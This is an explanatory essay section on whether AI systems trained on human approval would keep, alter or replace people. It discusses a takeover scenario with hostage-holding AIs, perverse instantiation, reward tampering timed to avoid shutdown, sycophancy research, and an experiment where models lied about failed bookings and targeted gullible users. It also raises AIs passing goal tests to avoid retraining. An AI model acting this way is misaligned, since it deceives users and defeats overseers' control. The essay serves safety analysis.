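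In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a scenario from early 2026 that changes some of the assumptions of *AI 2027*, two misaligned AIs have gained control of conventional and biological weapons in several countries. They tell a third AI, Elara-3, which cares about people, that they are willing to use everything they have to seize control, but would rather settle. Elara-3 has already persuaded the American government to take threats from the countries these AIs influence seriously, because the AIs don't fear retaliation as human leaders do.

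The two misaligned AIs would probably lose a war. A month earlier they had put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent, so fighting for everything would have won them about a tenth of space on average. Under the deal they get three-quarters, and Elara-3 keeps a quarter for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts these terms because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, and because it prefers a small, safe share to the risk of losing everything. The scenario doesn't separate the two motives, and its numbers are assumptions.

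In this scenario, humans are in effect hostages without being imprisoned, because the misaligned AIs' weapons can reach even those living under Elara-3's protection. People remain hostages after the AIs agree to a treaty, because making enough of the new chips to enforce it takes most of 2028. If the treaty breaks down before enough chips are made, the two misaligned AIs are ready to resume their plan to take over.

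## AI systems whose goal is a human response

In the cases so far, an AI keeps people to get something else, such as zinc, data or a rival's concessions. An AI whose goal is a human response might want people's reactions for their own sake. If it wants people to approve of its answers, their approval is part of the goal itself. A better machine can replace a human miner without loss, but it can replace a person who approves of answers only if a machine's approval also counts toward the goal.

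### From ratings to a goal

Companies train chatbots partly on how people react to them. A person, or another AI that predicts what people would prefer, scores the model's answers to questions. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the score is the model's reward. The reward can come from a paid rater, from a customer who clicks a thumbs-up, or from how many minutes the customer keeps chatting.

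Nobody writes a goal into the model during this process. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that her business plan is brilliant, and she clicks the thumbs-up. Training strengthens whatever produced that answer, which might have been tracking her mood, the phrases that usually come before a click, or the click itself. After millions of such adjustments, a model that can plan might pursue one of these things for its own sake. It might instead end up with an unrelated goal, or with only a habit of agreeing. Human evolution is a rough precedent, since natural selection favored people who left surviving children, but many of their descendants have a stronger desire for sugar than for children.

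### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training AI on human reactions as a safety measure. He doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence with laws, because laws are ambiguous and it would find the loopholes. He wanted machines to love people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, so that human happiness rewarded their behavior and unhappiness punished it.

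Hibbard immediately saw the danger that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their average is 0.6, and the death of the unhappiest raises it to 0.75. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each child and gives the most attention where it is needed.

Yudkowsky objected in 2003 that drugs or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins would satisfy a goal based on happy expressions. He argued that the plan would seem to work until the AI had the power to replace people. Hibbard answered on the same mailing list that only an unintelligent machine would behave like this. An intelligent one, he argued, would learn that human happiness goes with family, freedom and a worthwhile job, and that drug addiction goes with unhappiness. He wrote that he loved hearing happiness in his wife's voice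 but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky later suggested that such an AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because it assumed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI could tell a molecular smiley from a human smile and still count both as smiles, just as people count the Mona Lisa's smile although she is only paint. The AI's training examples might include smiles, frowns, cats and boats but no molecular smileys, so they don't settle whether a molecular smiley counts. If the AI later meets 100 new kinds of object, each of which could count or not, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways to extend the concept, and all of them fit the training examples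 perfectly. People reject the molecular smiley because they know it isn't what they wanted from the AI, but the training pictures don't contain that knowledge.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know a molecular smiley from a happy person. Today's language models can readily make the same distinction, which weakens the claim that examples can't teach such a concept. But an AI can know what its designers meant without wanting it. Yudkowsky also has an argument that doesn't require the AI to misunderstand anything. Suppose it learned exactly what Hibbard would call a human smile. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it had advanced technology, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies.

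### Three goals that earn the same ratings

Training on approval could produce at least three goals. The AI might want living people to approve of it. It might want anything that resembles approval closely enough, whether or not a person is involved. Or it might want only the score that its training software receives.

| What the AI wants | Do people survive? | How many, and in what condition | Effect of greater capability |
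|---|---|---|---|
| Approval from living people | Yes, indefinitely | From one to many billions, probably altered to approve easily | It can alter people instead of pleasing them |
| Anything resembling approval | Until imitations take fewer resources | At first everyone it can reach, flattered or manipulated; later nobody | It can make the imitations |
| The recorded score | Until it controls the record | At first those who control the score, pleased, deceived or threatened; later nobody | It can take over the record |

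A weak AI would behave much the same with any of these goals. It couldn't alter people, imitate them convincingly or seize the record, so it would have to earn good ratings from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares work through similar cases in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users and keep them talking. If Mink ended up wanting exactly what it was trained to do, it might keep people in captivity and have them chat with it happily all day. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic that training would instill the intended goal so exactly. If the link between training and goals is slightly more complicated, Mink prefers artificial conversation partners and has no use for people. If the link is more complicated still, Mink prefers some strange string of text that triggers its sense of user delight more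 strongly than any conversation could, much as an artificial sweetener can taste sweeter than fruit.

Mink shows that a small change to an AI's goal can be enough to remove people from it. Because Mink is a thought experiment, it can't establish how likely any of these outcomes is.

### When only living people count

In the inequality *B* > *U* + *R*, the benefit of keeping a worker, *B*, can't exceed the cost of a substitute. An AI that wants approval from living people has no substitute for them, so this limit doesn't apply. If approval is all it wants, everything else it owns is useful only for getting more approval, so it would keep some people no matter how capable it became.

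How many it keeps depends on how the goal adds up approval.

| What the AI maximizes | People it would keep |
|---|---|
| Total approval | As many as it can support |
| Average approval | One who always approves, and perhaps some spares |
| Total time people spend with it | As many as it can support, awake as long as possible |
| Approval from each person now alive | The present population, if the dead count as not approving |

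An AI that wanted total approval would support the largest population, but probably not people like those now alive. If it has resources *W*, and each person takes *c* to keep and supplies approval *a*, the total is

*a* × *W* / *c*

so it does best with whatever kind of person has the highest *a*/*c*. Suppose *W* is 1,000. An ordinary person supplies 0.6 and takes 10 to keep, so the AI can support 100 of them and get 60 units of approval. An altered person who approves of everything and takes only 2 to keep supplies 1. The AI can support 500 of these and get 500 units. By the efficiency argument, it would replace ordinary people with altered ones, even though it never replaced people with machines. It could produce the altered people by surgery, drugs or breeding.

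Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, calls this kind of outcome a perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. An AI told to make people smile might paralyze their faces in a smile. If its makers changed the goal to making people happy, it might put electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. Those people might at least feel happy, but an AI that wanted approval would have no reason to care whether people were happy, because someone in constant pain who always approved would serve it as well as someone who was content.

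Before it could alter people, the AI might treat them very well, because most people approve more readily when they are healthy, free and well fed, and this might be the easiest way to win their approval. The good treatment would end when altering people became easier than pleasing them. Until then, people would probably be better off than they would ever be under the other reasons for keeping humans.

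#### Hibbard's change of mind

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concedes that his original proposal might lead an AI to alter people so that they express more happiness. One drawing in the book shows an AI that first earns its reward by helping a man and then operates on his brain so that he rewards it whether or not it helps.

His remedy is to change who does the judging. In the faulty version, the AI tries to maximize

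average of *u*(person later, future)

where *u* is how highly the person, as they will be by then, rates that future. Hibbard replaces this with

average of *u*(person now, future)

Suppose an AI could operate on Ann so that she loved living in a box. She would rate that life at 1 after the operation, but she might rate it at 0.05 if the AI showed it to her today. Hibbard's design counts only today's rating, so the AI gains nothing by changing her taste. Creating new, easily pleased people doesn't help either, because the list of people is fixed at the start. Anyone who dies stays on the list with a rating of zero, so the AI can't raise the average by killing dissatisfied people.

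No AI could ask eight billion people about every possible future, so Hibbard's AI would build models of them and use the models to predict their ratings. The AI would then no longer need living people as judges. They would survive because their deaths would lower the average rating. Most people would also give poor ratings to futures in which they were kept in boxes. The AI's goal is then closer to giving people the lives they want than to winning their approval.

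Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe if an AI kept serving people's old values after those values had changed, so he has it relearn them regularly. But an AI that is maximizing today's values has a reason to prevent the next update. Hibbard makes the updates a fixed part of the design instead of leaving them to the AI, and he acknowledges that this can conflict with what the AI is maximizing. He also admits that nobody could compute his formulas exactly, even with all the resources in the universe, so a real system would have to approximate them.

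Ordinary training on ratings is closer to the version he rejected, because a customer clicks the thumbs-up after the conversation, when the chatbot has already had a chance to influence what she wants.

### When an imitation will do

An AI that wants something resembling approval could in principle use a substitute for people, and how soon depends on how close the resemblance must be. If only a detailed simulation of a human brain counted, people might remain the better choice for some time, because running the simulation on present chips could take about a megawatt. They would stop being the better choice very early if a recorded voice saying "thank you" were enough, because a player for the recording might use one watt. By the earlier estimate, solar panels on the cropland that feeds one person would supply roughly 80 kilowatts, enough to run 80,000 of these players.

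A more careful definition of approval may not help. In 2004 Hibbard changed his proposal so that people's agreement would correct the AI's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might then mass-produce things it classified as programmers agreeing that they saw happiness. It could point these things at hydrogen atoms, which are plentiful.

If only a detailed simulation counted, something like human minds would survive even though people didn't. The AI would have the same incentive to alter those minds as to alter living people, and it could do so much more easily, by editing a file.

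People might get no warning before an AI replaced them with imitations. An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) describes developers who show an AI examples of happy, smiling people. At first the AI makes real people smile, so the method seems to work. Once it is intelligent enough to make tiny molecular smiley faces, it switches to those. Until then, real people would be its only source of smiles, and they would rate it highly.

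### When only the score matters

An AI might also decide that its goal is the number used to report a human's satisfaction. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this possibility would arise for a sufficiently advanced AI that learns its goal from rewards. Suppose an operator enters a high number whenever she is satisfied. The AI could theorize that its goal is to satisfy the operator, or that its goal is to receive a high number. Its experience so far fits both theories, because the two have always happened together.

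The AI could test which theory is right by making a high number arrive when the operator isn't satisfied. If it still receives the reward, that supports the theory about the number. This result would stand even if the operator objected that she meant something else, because the AI is trying to predict its reward.

An AI would have reason to run the test even if it thought the theory about the number was probably wrong. Suppose it earns 0.8 a day by satisfying the operator and sees a 10 percent chance that controlling the number would earn it 1 a day. Trying this for a day yields 0.1 on average, which is 0.7 less than satisfying the operator. If the theory is right, the AI gains an extra 0.2 a day from then on. Over 10,000 days that comes to 2,000, and a 10 percent chance of 2,000 is worth 200.

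The calculation leaves out the risk that the AI is caught. An AI that expected its operator to notice and shut it down would do better to wait until the operator could no longer do so.

Cohen and colleagues consider several ways to prevent this, such as making the AI care only about the near future or training it to imitate people, but have concerns about each. Two of the researchers wrote in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced AI of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

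People matter to such an AI only while they control its score. If 200 engineers and raters could change the score, the AI would have a reason to please, deceive or threaten them, and no reason to care about anyone else. If the record accepted entries only from a living person, the AI might need to keep one person alive to make entries until it could bypass the check. Once it could, *B* would be zero, but *R* would not be, because people might still unplug the computer or reset the record.

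An AI with a perfect score might still not leave people alone, because it could try to make the score more secure. If it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing control, it could use more land and energy to cut the chance to one in two million. Even an improvement that small would be worth making, because the AI would have nothing else to use the resources for.

One objection is that such an AI might never become dangerous. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* suggests that an agent that takes over its own reward may be unable to become superintelligent, because it doesn't model itself and so can't protect or improve its hardware. That could well happen to a simple agent that took over its reward early. It is less likely for an AI that understands that its score is stored on a computer and that people can switch the computer off. Developers might also have made the AI very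 capable before it could reach the stored score.

### Flattery in present chatbots

Training on human approval already makes chatbots sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users too much or flatter them. Anthropic's *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and the AI systems that companies use to predict people's preferences sometimes gave the flattering answer a higher score too.

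*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes how training turns that preference into more flattery. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a simple case, let *p* be the fraction of answers in which the untrained model agrees with the user, *G* the average extra reward for agreeing, and β the strength of the training. If the training is fairly light, *p* rises by about

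β × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *G*

If *p* is 40 percent, β is 1 and *G* is 0.5, the model's agreement rate rises from 40 percent to about 52 percent. Agreement increases whenever *G* is above zero, even if no rater meant to reward flattery.

Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the model GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update reached all ChatGPT users on April 25. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

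Before the launch, a few expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but it did well on standard tests and most of the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It now believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the clicks probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But it is a clear case of a model that did well on a measure of approval while its makers came to think it was serving people badly.

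Controlled studies have found the same conflict between approval and good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, and three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one of the model tests, detailed in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the models read 2,000 posts by people judged to be in the wrong by readers of an online forum. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51 percent of cases.

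In one of the experiments, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Some talked to a flattering version and the rest to one that didn't flatter them. Afterward, the flattered group rated themselves 25 percent more in the right than the other group did and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again.

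Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, but their evidence is what people said they intended to do after one conversation. They didn't measure how much time anyone later spent with the AI. In 2023, the chatbot company Chai Research trained a separate program to predict which replies would keep users talking, and used it to choose among the replies a chatbot proposed. The company reported that average conversations became up to 70 percent longer. This shows that a company can increase the time people spend with a chatbot by selecting replies for that purpose, but it doesn't show that flattery kept them talking.

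#### Targeting 2 percent of users

The most detailed experiment on where such training can lead used much weaker models than today's. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

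In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the model's booking software always failed, and the user couldn't see this. Admitting the failure tended to get a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to talk the user out of going, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

In another setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and some wanted encouragement to take drugs or do something violent. Williams and colleagues arranged for only 2 percent of users to reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged them, but gave everyone else sensible advice.

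The usual remedies worked poorly. The harmful behavior persisted even when three-quarters of the training data came from standard safety datasets. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking setting it mainly replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user. The harmful models often showed no problems on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

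Williams and colleagues used no real users, and they designed the feedback to reward harmful behavior. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training became unstable when they tried up to ten. They got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by present standards. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this kind of training can teach a model to single out gullible people, but poor evidence about how often commercial training does so.

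### Why flattery doesn't reveal the goal

An AI that wants approval from living people would flatter them. So would one that would settle for an imitation of approval, one that wants only the score, and one that has no goal but has picked up the habit. Suppose these four are equally likely at first, and each would produce the flattery that researchers observe with a probability of 90 percent. After the observation, the chance of each is

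(0.25 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.25

which is exactly what it was before. The evidence does count against an AI whose goal is to give honest help. If such an AI would flatter people only 10 percent of the time, observing flattery makes it nine times less likely relative to each of the others.

To tell whether an AI wants responses from living people or would accept imitations, researchers would have to watch an AI that could get its reward either way. Williams and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence, because language models played all the users and gave every thumbs-up. They note that developers also use simulated human feedback to train leading models. This kind of training never gives a model a higher score for caring whether a living person is involved. That is a small reason to expect a goal that imitations could satisfy, though a model that also learned from real people's ratings might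 still come to care about people.

There is also a little evidence about the recorded score. Williams and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained models on increasingly serious ways to game a task. The models then tampered with their own reward, but very rarely. Even a model that tampers often might be repeating a trick it learned in training, without caring about the score for its own sake.

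Reading a model's reasoning may not show what its goal is either. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to encourage drug use because doing so earned a thumbs-up. When they let it reason privately in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said.

Researchers could test a more capable AI's goals by offering it a choice between a real person's approval and an imitation, or between either of these and control of the score. An AI that understood the test might choose the real person anyway, because it expected developers to retrain it if it didn't. Even if the AI chose honestly, the result would apply only to that model, and the further training needed to make it far more capable could change its goals.
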